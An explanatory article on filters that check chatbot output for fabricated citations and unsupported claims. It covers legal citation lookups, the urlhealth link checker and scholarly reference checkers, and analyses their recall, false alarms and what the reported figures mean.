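# Post-generation filters that check citations and factual claims in chatbot output

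## What these filters do and how their effect is measured

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, which write by predicting one piece of text after another. Such a model sometimes invents a court case or a journal article and presents it as real. This is called a *fabrication*, whether or not the model in any sense "knew" it was inventing. Most researchers say "hallucination", which also covers other kinds of mistake. A developer can try to train a model to fabricate less, or leave the model unchanged and check what it has written before the user sees it. This check is called a *post-generation filter*. Some filters are a few dozen lines of code that test whether a link opens, while others use a second language model to review the whole draft.

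### One invented case, from draft to user

In early 2023 Steven Schwartz, a New York lawyer, used ChatGPT to research a filing for a client who said he had been injured on a flight. The authorities ChatGPT supplied included *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, 925 F.3d 1339 (11th Cir. 2019). The citation points to volume 925 of the Federal Reporter, third series, page 1339, but the case does not exist. Judge Castel's *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (2023) records that the appeals court's clerk confirmed this, and that the page belongs to a different decision, *J.D. v. Azar*, which starts at page 1291. Schwartz testified that he had looked for the full text of *Varghese* and failed to find it. "I just never thought it could be made up," he said. Nothing in the record suggests that ChatGPT's output was checked before it reached him.

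The Free Law Project, a nonprofit that runs the free court-opinion database CourtListener, offers a tool that could check citations before a chatbot's answer reaches the user. According to the project's *Citation Lookup and Verification API*, a program called Eyecite finds every case citation in a block of text and looks up its volume, reporter and page among some 18 million citations. For each citation, it returns 200 for a match, 404 for no match, 300 for several matches, or 400 for a reporter that does not exist. *Varghese* should return 404, since its page number falls in the middle of another opinion. The product using the lookup can then remove the citation, mark it with a warning, or send the draft back to the model, so that Schwartz does not receive *Varghese* as an apparently valid precedent.

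The same episode also shows how such a lookup can fail. The invented *Varghese* opinion cites *Holliday v. Atl. Capital Corp.*, 738 F.2d 1153, which does not exist either, but that citation belongs to a real case, *Gibbs v. Maxwell House*. The lookup would return code 200 and the record for *Gibbs*, so a filter would accept *Holliday* unless it compared the case names as well as checking the code. The lookup does not cover statutes or law journal articles.

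Claude users have had access to this lookup since May 2026, when O'Diah (2026), in *AI Tools and Assistants such as Claude Can Now Connect to CourtListener*, announced a connector for it. The user has to add the connector, and one of the suggested prompts is a request to verify every citation in a brief. That helps a lawyer who already suspects a problem, but it would have done less for Schwartz, who didn't suspect one. Any claim about what users receive therefore depends on whether the check runs only on request or on every answer.

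### Three ways an answer can fail

The source *Varghese* does not exist, and an *existence check* tests for this. Fabricated references tend to pass a casual check because each part looks plausible, even though the combination matches no real source. *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?* (2026) describes the patterns in invented academic references: a real journal paired with a title it never published, real-sounding surnames from the field recombined into author lists that match no paper, and titles that nearly paraphrase real ones.

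Some citations are only partly wrong, which makes them hard to classify. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) separates references to papers that do not exist from references to real papers with the wrong authors, year or identifier, and *Zero-Cost Detection of Fabricated Citations* (2026) treats blends of real and invented details as a separate level. A lookup usually requires a minimum similarity score between the cited title and the indexed one. Setting it high enough to exclude near-copies can also reject real papers cited with typing errors.

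A *misgrounded citation* refers to a real source that does not support the claim attached to it. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) gives an example from a Pennsylvania lawsuit. A lawyer cited *Blackwell v. Eskin*, a real 2007 decision, for the rule that a plaintiff must show the precise content and origin of a defamatory statement. The decision contains no opinion on identifying a speaker's defamatory words. An existence check passes this citation because the decision is real. Catching the error requires a *support check*, which tests whether the source supports the claim and therefore needs the source's text as well as a record that it exists.

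Liu and colleagues planted errors in excerpts from real appeal briefs and gave GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, tools to search legal databases and the web. According to their companion post, *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson), the model caught all of the non-existent cases and 97.1% of the mismatched case names, but 84.0% of the misstated holdings and only 18.2% of the wrong page references. It missed most of the wrong page references because free databases often lack the official page numbers.

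Finally, an answer can make a false claim without giving a source, so the filter must find its own evidence. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) describes such a filter for answers about heart disease, which checks each claim against the published guidelines and labels it supported, refuted or unverifiable. A true statement that the guidelines do not cover can be labeled unverifiable as easily as an invented one, so a filter that deletes everything unverifiable will delete some true statements too.

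These failures can occur together, and a single "hallucination rate" does not show which one a filter is reducing. *HalluHard* (2026), a test of chatbots over several turns of conversation, separately records whether the reference exists and whether its content supports the claim. It counts a hallucination if the answer to either is no, and has another field for cases where the check itself could not be completed.

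### The common steps

Most filters extract something to check, look up evidence, reach a verdict and then act on it. Extracting web links takes only simple pattern matching, but ordinary prose requires *claim decomposition*, which splits the answer into short statements that can be checked separately. The size of these statements matters. *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat, 2026) gives an example from its own system, which left this sentence whole: "She was arrested on March 26 and could face 15 years in prison." The source document supports the 15 years but does not mention the arrest date, and the system could only accept or reject both claims together.

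The lookup may be a request to a web server, a database query or a full search. *HalluHard*'s judge uses a language model to write search queries, fetches five candidate sources at a time, and stops when the model decides the evidence is sufficient or after five rounds. The verdict can be as blunt as a 404 code. Where a model has to read and decide, there is usually a score with a cut-off. Mulakkayala and colleagues asked a model whether the source supported each claim and compared the probabilities it gave to the two possible answers:

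P(support) = P("Yes") / (P("Yes") + P("No"))

Any claim below 0.50 went to repair. *Cross-platform epistemic verification for improving factual reliability in AI-generated news summarization* (2026) warns that a model checking its own work at this step may repeat the reasoning that produced the mistake.

If a claim fails the check, the filter can delete the sentence that contains it, but deleting the sentence about the arrest also removes the part that was true. Substituting text from the source gives "She could be sentenced to 15 years in prison." Rewriting gives "She could face 15 years in prison," which reads better, but the model may introduce a new error, so Mulakkayala and colleagues check each rewrite again before accepting it. The filter can also flag the claim and leave it in place for the reader to check, or send the draft back for the model to regenerate. A developer may keep a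 *filter log* of what the filter flagged, why, and what happened next.

Filters differ from *retrieval before generation*, in which a search system gives the model documents to use as it writes. The two often use the same search engine, but a filter uses the documents to check an answer after it is written. In the cardiology system, GPT-5.4 answers without documents, and the guideline passages enter only at the checking stage. Its designers chose this so that hallucinations would occur naturally and they could study the correction. Retrieval does not make filters redundant. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) point out that a system citing only from a fixed collection cannot invent a link, whereas live products may generate links from what the model learned in training. They found apparently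 invented links in the output of all ten search-equipped systems they compared on one set of research questions.

Retraining differs more from filtering because it changes the model's *weights*, the learned numbers that determine what the model writes, while a filter changes only the output text.

### Recall and false alarms

Two numbers measure how well a filter separates fabricated items from genuine ones. *Recall* is the share of fabrications it catches. The *false-alarm rate* is the share of genuine items it wrongly flags. Both are needed to judge a filter, since one that flags everything has perfect recall but a false-alarm rate of 100%.

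Mulakkayala and colleagues compared their checker with human annotations on 6,921 claims, of which 1,206 contained something the source did not support. The checker flagged 1,035 of those, a recall of 85.8%. It also flagged 1,549 of the 5,715 supported claims, a false-alarm rate of 27%. Lowering the cut-off from 0.50 to 0.10 reduces recall to 78.9% and false alarms to 19%, while raising it to 0.90 increases them to 91.0% and 39%.

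Some false alarms occur because the database a filter checks is incomplete. The legal test set of Liu and colleagues contained 129 genuine citations that CourtListener's lookup could not find. Qwen3.5-27B, a smaller open model, flagged 65.9% of them as fabrications. GPT-5, which more often searched other sources before deciding, flagged 24.0%. A failed lookup is therefore decent evidence that a citation to a famous reporter series is fabricated, but much weaker evidence for an obscure case.

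Studies often report *precision*, the share of flagged items that are actually bad. Precision depends on how many of the checked items are bad, so a benchmark result is a poor guide to precision in a product. If a filter with 90% recall and a 5% false-alarm rate checks 1,000 citations, 10 of them fabricated, it catches 9 fabrications and rejects about 50 genuine citations, for a precision of about 15%. With the same filter, precision falls further as the model fabricates fewer citations.

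### What the user receives and what the model does

The *disposition to fabricate* is how often the model itself produces fabrications under stated conditions, measured before any filter acts. The *delivered error rate* is the share of citations or claims reaching the user that are false or fabricated, after the filter has acted. If p is the disposition, r the recall and f the false-alarm rate, and the filter simply deletes what it flags, then

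delivered error rate = p(1 − r) / [p(1 − r) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

Suppose model A writes 1,000 citations, of which 100 are fabricated. Its filter removes 90% of the fabricated citations and wrongly removes 5% of the 900 genuine ones, so the user receives 855 genuine citations and 10 fabricated ones. Model B fabricates 200 of its 1,000 citations, but its filter catches 95.5% of them, so 9 reach the user.

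| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Citations written | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Fabrications among them | 100 | 200 |
| Filter's recall | 90% | 95.5% |
| Filter's false-alarm rate | 5% | 5% |
| Fabrications delivered | 10 | 9 |
| Genuine citations delivered | 855 | 760 |
| Delivered error rate | 10 in 865 (1.16%) | 9 in 769 (1.17%) |

Users cannot tell these two models apart. Model B's answers contain somewhat fewer citations, but readers don't know how many were in the drafts. The developer could see the difference in a filter log, which would record 135 items removed from model A's drafts and 231 from model B's. The difference remains in citations the filter does not check. If both products rely on a lookup that covers court cases but not statutes, and the models invent statutes as often as they invent cases, then one in ten statutes cited by model A and one in five cited by model B are fabricated.

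A filter can also improve the delivered error rate by deleting genuine material. If model A's filter catches 99% of fabrications but also deletes half of the genuine citations, the user gets 1 fabrication in 451 citations, or 0.22%. That rate looks five times better, but the filter has removed 450 genuine references. Mulakkayala and colleagues make the same criticism of hallucination scores in general, and their results support it. Of their three repair methods, deletion reduced the measured error most but kept only 64.3% of the text. A delivered error rate should therefore be reported with the amount of material that survived the filter.

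The arithmetic above is simplified because it treats all fabrications as equally easy to catch. Judging by the legal results, a filter removes nearly all invented cases but a smaller share of misstated ones. The errors that reach the user are therefore disproportionately ones that a reader would also struggle to spot.

A model's tendency to fabricate citations is straightforward to measure. Liu and colleagues gave the same 92 legal drafting prompts to eight ChatGPT models and checked more than 8,000 case citations themselves. GPT-5.1, from November 2025, fabricated 6.57% of its citations, compared with 1.23% for the best of the mid-2024 models. They counted only non-existent cases and mismatched names, so misgrounded citations, which cite real cases that don't support the claim, would add to these rates.

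A filter doesn't change the model's weights, so a lower error rate in the delivered output is not evidence that the model fabricates less. The questions that require evidence are how much a given filter removes, what it lets through, and whether anyone still measures the model's output without the filter.

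## Testing whether cited web pages exist: the urlhealth study

The easiest way to check that a cited web page exists is to test whether its link opens. In April 2026, Rao and colleagues published urlhealth, a free program that does this. It is 83 lines of Python and uses no language model, so a product could run it on every link in every answer. They also measured how often chatbots' links fail, then gave the program to three chatbots and tested whether their links improved.

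### How urlhealth classifies a link

Suppose a chatbot cites a page on a hospital's website. urlhealth first sends the hospital's server a HEAD request, which gets the page's status code without downloading the page. Some servers reject this kind of request, so if the code is 403, 405 or 501, urlhealth tries again with a GET request, the kind a browser uses to load a page. PyPI's *urlhealth* page, the program's entry in the public index of Python software, gives the rules for what happens next:

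| Server's response | Wayback Machine lookup | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 200 (page found) | none | LIVE |
| 404 (page not found) | archived copy exists | DEAD |
| 404 (page not found) | no archived copy | LIKELY_HALLUCINATED |
| Any other code, or no connection | none | UNKNOWN |

The Wayback Machine is the Internet Archive's public collection of past copies of web pages. If it holds a copy of the hospital's page, the page once existed and has since moved or disappeared, a problem called *link rot*. urlhealth then also returns the archived copy's address, so the product can send the reader there instead of deleting the citation. If the archive holds no copy, the chatbot probably made the address up. *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (2024) had already applied this reasoning to medical answers. It looked up their broken links in the archive, found that few had ever worked,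 and concluded that the models had invented the rest.

The rules leave some gaps. If the chatbot invents a whole website, no server exists to return a 404, so the connection fails and the link gets the label UNKNOWN. A link that returns 410, the code for a permanently removed page, also gets the label UNKNOWN. Because urlhealth doesn't check the page's content, a link to a page that displays "page not found" but returns code 200 gets the label LIVE.

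### What the survey counted

For their survey, Rao and colleagues used a broader test than the one they built into urlhealth. They counted a link as *non-resolving* if the connection failed or the server returned any error code except 403, which usually means the site blocks automated visitors. They looked up every non-resolving link in the Wayback Machine and counted those with no archived copy as hallucinated.

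One set of links comes from DRBench, a benchmark of 100 research questions in Chinese and English that includes answers from 23 systems. Rao and colleagues analyzed ten of these systems. They report 53,090 links, but their counts for the ten systems add up to 23,269, so the larger number probably covers the whole benchmark. The other set has 168,021 links from answers by Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 to questions from ExpertQA, a benchmark written by specialists in 32 fields.

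In the DRBench answers, between 5.4% and 18.5% of each system's links were non-resolving, and between 3.0% and 13.3% counted as hallucinated. Six of the ten systems show the range:

| System | Links | Non-resolving | No archived copy ("hallucinated") | Archived copy (link rot) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 1,735 | 8.5% | 3.2% | 5.2% |
| OpenAI deep research | 4,121 | 10.1% | 3.5% | 6.6% |
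| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 1,609 | 5.9% | 4.8% | 1.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 336 | 5.4% | 5.4% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4o search preview | 387 | 8.8% | 8.8% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro deep research | 11,309 | 18.5% | 13.3% | 5.2% |

Deep research agents run many searches and then write a long report. Rao and colleagues pooled the links from two such agents, Google's and OpenAI's, and found that 10.7% were hallucinated, compared with 4.8% for the eight systems that answer after a simpler search. The higher pooled rate mostly reflects Google's agent, which wrote almost three quarters of the links. OpenAI's agent had a rate of 3.5%, lower than that of every other OpenAI system and every Google system in the survey.

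Both Gemini rows in the table use Gemini 2.5 Pro, yet the hallucinated share is 4.8% in one and 13.3% in the other. How often a model invents links therefore depends heavily on the task and on the software around it. The rates also cover only links in finished answers. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic may already remove some bad links before sending an answer, and this can't be detected from the answers alone.

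On ExpertQA, the share of links that failed ranged from 4.20% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 9.38% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and by field from 5.4% in business to 11.4% in theology. These figures are harder to interpret because Rao and colleagues took the links from the data that each provider's interface returns alongside the answer, not from the answer's text. For OpenAI and Anthropic, they used the fields that list what the search tool found. A chatbot cites only some of those pages. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (Amani, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-5.3-chat cited about 11% of the pages its searches returned and Claude Sonnet 4.6 about 40%. A dead page among the search results is a fault in the search index, not something the model made up, so most of the links in the survey provide little evidence about fabrication.

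### Link rot or invention

Rao and colleagues infer how each system gets its links from how many of its broken links had rotted and how many were never archived. GPT-4.1, GPT-4o search preview and the smaller versions of both together produced about 110 broken links, none of which were in the archive. This suggests that the models wrote those addresses from memory instead of copying them from search results. For OpenAI's agent and the two Claude systems, the archive had copies of more than 60% of the broken links, which suggests that these systems ran real searches on a slightly out-of-date index. The researchers suspect that the model behind Google's agent blends parts of addresses from pages it has read. They could not confirm any of these explanations without access to the companies' systems.

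Data collected by Amani and colleagues can be used to test this reasoning because they show which of the cited links the search tool had returned. They cover 171,264 conversations donated by 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek. The researchers classified the cited links as urlhealth does, except that they treated code 410 like 404.

A missing archive copy seems to be an unreliable sign that a chatbot invented a link. If it were reliable, it should be rare among links that the search tool supplied and more common among the others. For ChatGPT, the study labeled 2.00% of the 159,580 cited links from search results "hallucinated", compared with 0.97% of the 8,930 other links. DeepSeek's records attach citations only to search results, and 1.73% of its links still got the label. Amani and colleagues conclude that hallucinations occur among both kinds of link, but a likelier explanation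 is that many of these pages were real and disappeared before the archive copied them.

The ChatGPT conversations go back to 2023, so the pages had time to disappear. When the researchers sent 1,000 of the users' prompts to newer models in 2026, only 1 of the 526 search results that GPT-5.3-chat cited got the label. But age cannot be the whole explanation, because in the same experiment Claude Sonnet 4.6 cited only links from its search results, and 1.78% of them still got the label.

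If around 2% of genuine search results can fail the test, archive gaps could account for much of the 3.0% and 3.2% hallucination rates that Rao and colleagues report for the two Claude systems. The 13.3% rate for Google's agent is too high for archive gaps to explain easily. Rao and colleagues call their rates conservative lower bounds, mainly because they left out HTTP 403 responses and other ambiguous cases. They acknowledge that archive gaps raise the rates, but they do not measure by how much.

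One could measure it by running the same test on links that people wrote before chatbots existed. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) describes a similar comparison for scholarly references. The paper treats the share of references that matched nothing before language models as the ordinary error rate, and counts only the increase since then as a sign of hallucination.

An archived copy of a dead page is also weak evidence that the chatbot found the link through a real search, because a model can remember the address of a page that has since gone offline. In the donated conversations, Claude cited 259 links that were not among its search results, and 17 of these (6.6%) were dead pages with archived copies. Among the links from its search results, the share was 1.4%. The sample is small, but it shows that a dead link can come from the model's memory as well as from an old search index.

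### Giving the models the checker

For the correction experiment, Rao and colleagues gave GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 the same 435 ExpertQA questions and let them call urlhealth. GPT-5.1 and Claude could call it while searching and writing. Gemini wrote its answer first and checked the links in a separate turn, because Google's interface does not allow a model to use its search and an outside tool in the same turn. The models could replace links that failed and check the replacements, over several rounds if necessary.

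| | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-resolving without urlhealth | 16.0% | 6.1% | 4.9% |
| Non-resolving with urlhealth | 0.6% | 0.1% | 0.8% |
| DEAD or LIKELY_HALLUCINATED among links proposed with urlhealth | 2.4% | 0.7% | 0.5% |
| UNKNOWN among links proposed with urlhealth | 19.7% | 10.3% | 20.2% |
| Links per question in the survey | 46.4 | 10.7 | 28.3 |
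| Links per question with urlhealth | 11.1 | 9.7 | 18.4 |
| Median number of rounds | 2 | 2 | 4 |

This is a correction loop rather than an external filter. The model has to call urlhealth, read the labels and act on them, and it can still leave a bad link in place. In a preliminary test, GPT-5-nano, a much smaller OpenAI model, called the tool but kept proposing links that urlhealth had already flagged. Some questions took up to 14 rounds. In the end, 48 hallucinated links remained, and 7.5% of the links in the model's final answers were not live. A few lines of code that deleted every link labeled LIKELY_HALLUCINATED would have removed those 48 links regardless of how the model used the tool.

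Deleting a broken link leaves the claim in the answer without a source. Replacing the link can be worse for the reader, because a model that searches for a working link after writing the claim may find a page that says something else. Rao and colleagues measured whether the final links worked, but not whether the replacements supported the claims.

The urlhealth study's main result is that fewer than 1% of links were non-resolving for all three models. This seems inconsistent with its detailed results for GPT-5.1, in which 1.8% of links are LIKELY_HALLUCINATED and another 0.6% are DEAD. The two figures probably count different links. The detailed results are percentages of all the links a model proposed, presumably including those it later replaced, while the appendix describes the 0.6% as the rate in final responses. This explanation fits GPT-5.1 and Gemini, whose final answers have a lower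 rate of non-resolving links than their proposals. It fits Claude less well, because its final rate of 0.8% is higher than the 0.5% among its proposed links. That could happen if Claude dropped many working links and kept the broken ones, but the paper does not give the number of links in the final answers.

If the explanation is right, replacing flagged links accounts for only a small part of the improvement. GPT-5.1's rate was 16.0% without urlhealth and 2.4% among the links it proposed with urlhealth, so most of the drop came before it replaced any links. The two rates may cover different kinds of links. The 16.0% appears to come from the survey's answers to the same questions, for which Rao and colleagues collected the pages that the search tool listed. With urlhealth, GPT-5.1 had about a quarter as many links per question, which suggests that these were the links it chose to cite. A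 model that picks the better pages from its search results will have fewer broken links even if it never checks them.

The baseline rates, measured without the tool, are also puzzling. urlhealth counts fewer kinds of error as broken than the survey did, so these rates should be lower than the survey's. Claude's is lower, at 4.9% compared with 9.38% in the survey, but GPT-5.1's is higher, at 16.0% compared with 8.47%, and so is Gemini's, at 6.1% compared with 4.20%. The 435 questions are only a fifth of ExpertQA and may be harder than average for those two models, but Rao and colleagues do not explain the difference. A fairer test would extract links the same way with and without urlhealth, and add a third condition in which the model gets the same instructions but no checker.

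The experiment shows that capable models can produce answers with very few links that return a 404. It is much weaker evidence for the size of the improvement, which Rao and colleagues put at a factor of 6 to 79. It also doesn't measure the models' tendency to fabricate links, because the model's first draft and its corrections are part of the same process.

### The links that urlhealth cannot judge

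With urlhealth available, 10% to 20% of links were still UNKNOWN, which Rao and colleagues call a practical ceiling on automated verification. To see what such links lead to, they used an automated browser to open 600 UNKNOWN links from the answers written without the tool. About 32% loaded normally, 57% led to a paywall or a page that blocks automated visitors, and 11% were dead.

Links labeled UNKNOWN do not count toward the "under 1%" result, even if they are dead. If the audit's rates for each model also hold for the links in the correction experiment, dead links among the unknowns would add about 2.2 percentage points for GPT-5.1, 1.4 for Gemini and 1.7 for Claude. Each of these rough estimates is larger than the model's reported rate, and adding them would bring the true share of broken links to roughly 1.5% to 3%.

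It could be higher still, because the audit counted a blocked link as "not dead" if the site was clearly working. A publisher that blocks automated visitors may show the same page for an invented article as for a real one. The browser could load only 15.9% of the links that had returned 403, while 83.8% led to some kind of block. Most of the 403 responses in the survey came from academic publishers such as ScienceDirect and MDPI, where an invented link would look especially convincing to a reader. Looking up the paper by title and author avoids this problem because it doesn't require opening the publisher's page.

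Developers who use urlhealth therefore have to decide what to do with links it labels unknown. Deleting them would remove up to a fifth of the links, most of them probably genuine. Keeping them would let through any invented link on a site that blocks automated visitors, and any link to a website that never existed. Marking them as unchecked is more honest, but users may start to ignore a mark that appears on every fifth link.

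### Allowing only links to pages the model has visited

Rao and colleagues suggest preventing invented links instead of removing them afterwards. The software around the model would let it cite only pages it had opened. They suspect that OpenAI's deep research agent already works similarly, which would explain why so few of its links are hallucinated. If they are right, the low rate is due to the product's design and is little evidence of how often the model would invent links without the restriction.

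*Octen-WebGR* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a search model with a related restriction. The model takes a search query and produces a two-part code that stands for one web address. At each step, the software allows only codes that appear in a table of 201 million addresses that people have clicked on, so the model cannot produce an address outside the table. In the company's own test on searches for a particular page, the model ranked the right page first for 59.6% of the traffic. General-purpose language models that wrote the address from memory did so for at most 37.5%. About 40% of the time, the search model's top result was still wrong or the right page was missing from the table.

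This kind of restriction has an advantage over urlhealth because it does not depend on the Wayback Machine or on servers that answer automated requests. However, it gives developers less information about the model's errors. urlhealth labels every link, and a developer can log these labels to see how often the model invents addresses and on which topics. Software that blocks an invented address before the model can write it leaves no failed link to record, unless the developer also tests the model without the restriction.

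Neither approach tests whether the page supports the claim, and for newer models unsupported claims are a bigger problem than links that don't open. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models as research agents and used a language model to judge whether each cited page supported its claim. Only 1 of 2,159 links from GPT-5.4 failed to open, so urlhealth would have had almost nothing to remove, but the judge found support for just 47.7% of the claims.

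## Looking up scholarly references: CiteCheck and CiteAudit

A bibliographic checker looks for a cited article in public indexes of scholarly work, so, unlike urlhealth, it doesn't need to open the publisher's page. It splits the reference into title, authors, year and venue (the journal or conference), searches the indexes for the title, and compares the reference with the closest record.

*CheckIfExist* (Abbonato, 2026) describes a free checker that can search several indexes, since none is complete. It starts with Crossref, which holds records for more than 140 million works with a DOI, the permanent identifier that publishers register. If the match is poor, it also queries Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, because Crossref can lack preprints, regional journals and older work.

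The comparison has to be approximate because genuine references contain typing errors and abbreviations. Most checkers count the single-character edits that turn one title into the other, called the Levenshtein distance, and divide by the length of the longer title:

similarity(a, b) = 1 − lev(a, b) / max(|a|, |b|)

Sixteen papers cite the 2020 machine-learning paper "AugMix: A Simple Data Processing Method to Improve Robustness and Uncertainty" as "AugMix: A Simple Method to Improve Robustness and Uncertainty under Data Shift". Ignoring capitals and punctuation, the titles are about 33 edits apart and the longer one has 77 characters, so their similarity is about 0.57. In *GhostCite*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) set the cut-off at 0.9, so their checker, CiteVerifier, flagged the reference. But probably no chatbot was involved, because the researchers found that the citation button on OpenReview,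 a site that hosts conference papers, supplies the wrong title.

### A real title with the wrong authors

Suppose a chatbot cites AugMix with the correct title, year and venue, but gives the authors as Alex Brown and James Wilson. The real first author is Hendrycks.

*CITECHECK* (Khajavi, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026) describes a checker for AI-written scientific reports. The checker labels a reference EXACT if it describes a real paper correctly, MINOR if the paper is real but some details are wrong, and MAJOR if no matching paper turns up. It looks up the arXiv number if there is one, then searches Crossref, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, and finally has a language model search the web. In this case, the correct title should lead to the AugMix record.

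A second language model then compares the reference with the record and gives a score from 0 to 10. Its instructions assign 4 or 5 to a reference with several wrong author names. Two fixed cut-offs turn the score into a label:

- 7.25 or more: EXACT
- at least 1.25 but less than 7.25: MINOR
- less than 1.25: MAJOR

The reference therefore gets the label MINOR. It would get the same label with a score of 2 or 3, which the instructions reserve for references that are "heavily corrupted" or describe a different paper.

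CiteCheck also instructs a reviewer model to treat entirely different authors as a MAJOR error. But it sends the reviewer only references whose titles match poorly, so the reviewer would never receive this one.

Other checkers would treat the same reference differently, judging by their published rules:

| Checker | How it treats the wrong authors | Result |
|---|---|---|
| CiteCheck | Score of about 4 or 5 out of 10 | MINOR |
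| CheckIfExist | 100 − 0.5 × (100 − 0) = 50, minus further penalties | Low confidence |
| CiteAudit | Rejects a reference that shares no surname with the record | Fake |
| CiteVerifier | Compares titles only | Valid |

MINOR is the most useful result here because the paper exists and the product can correct the author list from the record. A filter that deletes everything labeled "Fake" would remove a reference the reader could have found by its title.

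### Why planted errors are easier to catch

To test CiteCheck, Khajavi and colleagues collected 982 physics references. They left 356 unchanged. They had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, add minor errors to 300 and turn the other 326 into references to invented papers. They used 190 of the references to choose the cut-offs and tested the checker on the remaining 792.

CiteCheck labeled 88.9% of the test references correctly. Its F1, which combines precision and recall into one number, was 98.3 for MAJOR, 86.1 for EXACT and 81.7 for MINOR, for an average (macro-F1) of 88.7. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the model CiteCheck uses for scoring, reached a macro-F1 of only 68.7 when it judged the references from memory and 81.2 when it could search the web, so much of CiteCheck's accuracy comes from looking references up. The lookup alone took an average of 8.7 seconds per reference, and 13 seconds for invented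 ones.

The score of 98.3 for invented papers is weak evidence of how CiteCheck would handle a chatbot's own inventions. The invented papers came from GPT-4o-mini, which was told to change the title, authors, year and identifier together, and to put at least one made-up name in the title. One example was "Temporal Dynamics of Quantum Gravitational Waves Using the HelioTrace Method", by Farnsworth and Qanzar. No index is likely to contain anything similar. Chatbots often combine real surnames with a slightly altered real title, so a search returns a real paper that resembles the reference. Such a reference could easily score 2 or 3 and be labelled MINOR.

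The answer key may also contain mistakes. One of the supposedly correct originals dates a paper by Bean and Melchiorri to 2009, but its arXiv number, astro-ph/0110472, shows that it dates from October 2001. If the unchanged references include similar errors, CiteCheck was marked wrong for flagging them. This could explain part of the confusion between EXACT and MINOR.

*CiteAudit* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) checks whether a reference exists and its details are right, but not whether the source supports the claim, despite the paper's subtitle, "You Cited It, But Did You Read It?" The checker searches the web first, and searches Google Scholar and publishers' records if the result is unclear. A language model then labels the reference Real or Fake. Shi, Sun and colleagues tested the checker on both planted and naturally occurring errors.

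The table compares CiteAudit with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and the commercial checker GPTZero. The false-alarm rates come from the paper's counts.

| | Planted errors | Natural errors |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine references | 3,586 | 2,889 |
| Fake references | 2,500 | 467 |
| CiteAudit: accuracy | 96.6% | 94.9% |
| CiteAudit: recall | 97.1% | 95.1% |
| CiteAudit: false-alarm rate | 3.8% | 5.2% |
| CiteAudit: precision | 94.7% | 74.9% |
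| GPT-5.2: recall | 91.4% | 78.4% |
| GPT-5.2: false-alarm rate | 0% | 47.7% |
| GPTZero: recall | 72.4% | 72.4% |
| GPTZero: false-alarm rate | 17.4% | 47.0% |

CiteAudit's accuracy hardly changes from the planted set to the natural one, but its precision falls by 20 percentage points. Most of that fall comes from the smaller share of fake references, 14% in the natural set against 41% in the planted one, rather than from harder errors. Even with the same recall and false-alarm rate, precision would have dropped to about 80%. The remaining 5 or 6 points reflect worse performance.

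Shi and colleagues argue that their planted errors are realistic because GPTZero caught the same share of fakes in the planted set as in real manuscripts. But this comparison leaves out the genuine references, where GPTZero's false-alarm rate rose from 17% in the planted set to 47% in real manuscripts. A likely reason is that the planted set's genuine references came from clean database records, while those in real manuscripts are messier. That can't be the whole explanation, because Claude Sonnet 4.5's false-alarm rate fell from 94% to 26%. The researchers also found that general-purpose models don't reliably search even when told to, which could make the models' results erratic.

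Even the natural set is probably easier than real use, because Shi and colleagues dropped any reference they could not agree on after a thorough search, and those would be the hardest to check.

### What a false alarm costs

If a chatbot fabricated a fifth of its references, and CiteAudit had the same recall and false-alarm rate as it did on natural errors, about 82% of the references it flagged would be fake. Invalid references are much rarer in published papers. Xu and colleagues found 739 among 2.2 million, about 1 in 3,000. With the same recall and false-alarm rate, only about 1 in 160 of the references CiteAudit flagged in those papers would be invalid. A checker that works well on chatbot drafts could therefore be nearly useless for screening published papers unless people check what it flags.

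Xu and colleagues checked by hand the 2,530 references that CiteVerifier flagged, which took 16 research assistants about a month. They found that 1,301 were valid academic references, 490 pointed to websites, blogs or other non-academic sources, and only 739, or 29%, were invalid.

Some of those 739 may be genuine too. One cited paper, by "Zhao et al.", appears in Google Scholar only because other papers cite it. The researchers suspect that such references point to internal or restricted documents, but still count them as "ghost" citations. An author who had read such a document could not use an index search to prove that the reference was genuine.

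A false alarm can remove a chatbot user's only good source. If someone asks about a town's history and the best account is a thesis that no index lists, the filter may delete the citation without the user knowing. When the text being checked is a paper, the same error can lead to its author being accused of fabrication. CiteCheck's MAJOR label covers both invented papers and papers that the search failed to find, so a product that uses it should tell readers "not found" instead of "fabricated".

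### How often models invent references

Xu and colleagues also asked 13 models for references in 40 fields of computer science. Without search, the share with no matching title ranged from 14.7% to 95.3%:

| Model | Invalid references without search |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 14.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 21.4% |
| GPT-5 | 42.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59.7% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 80.3% |
| Hunyuan-A13B | 95.3% |

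No filter altered these references before the researchers counted them, so the rates are evidence about the models themselves. But the prompt was unusual because it required exactly 10, 20 or 30 references and forbade apologies or an empty list. A model asked for 10 references that could recall only six suitable papers had to invent four or break the instructions. A user who accepts a shorter list would probably see fewer inventions. On the other hand, CiteVerifier doesn't check authors, so it counts a real title with invented authors as valid.

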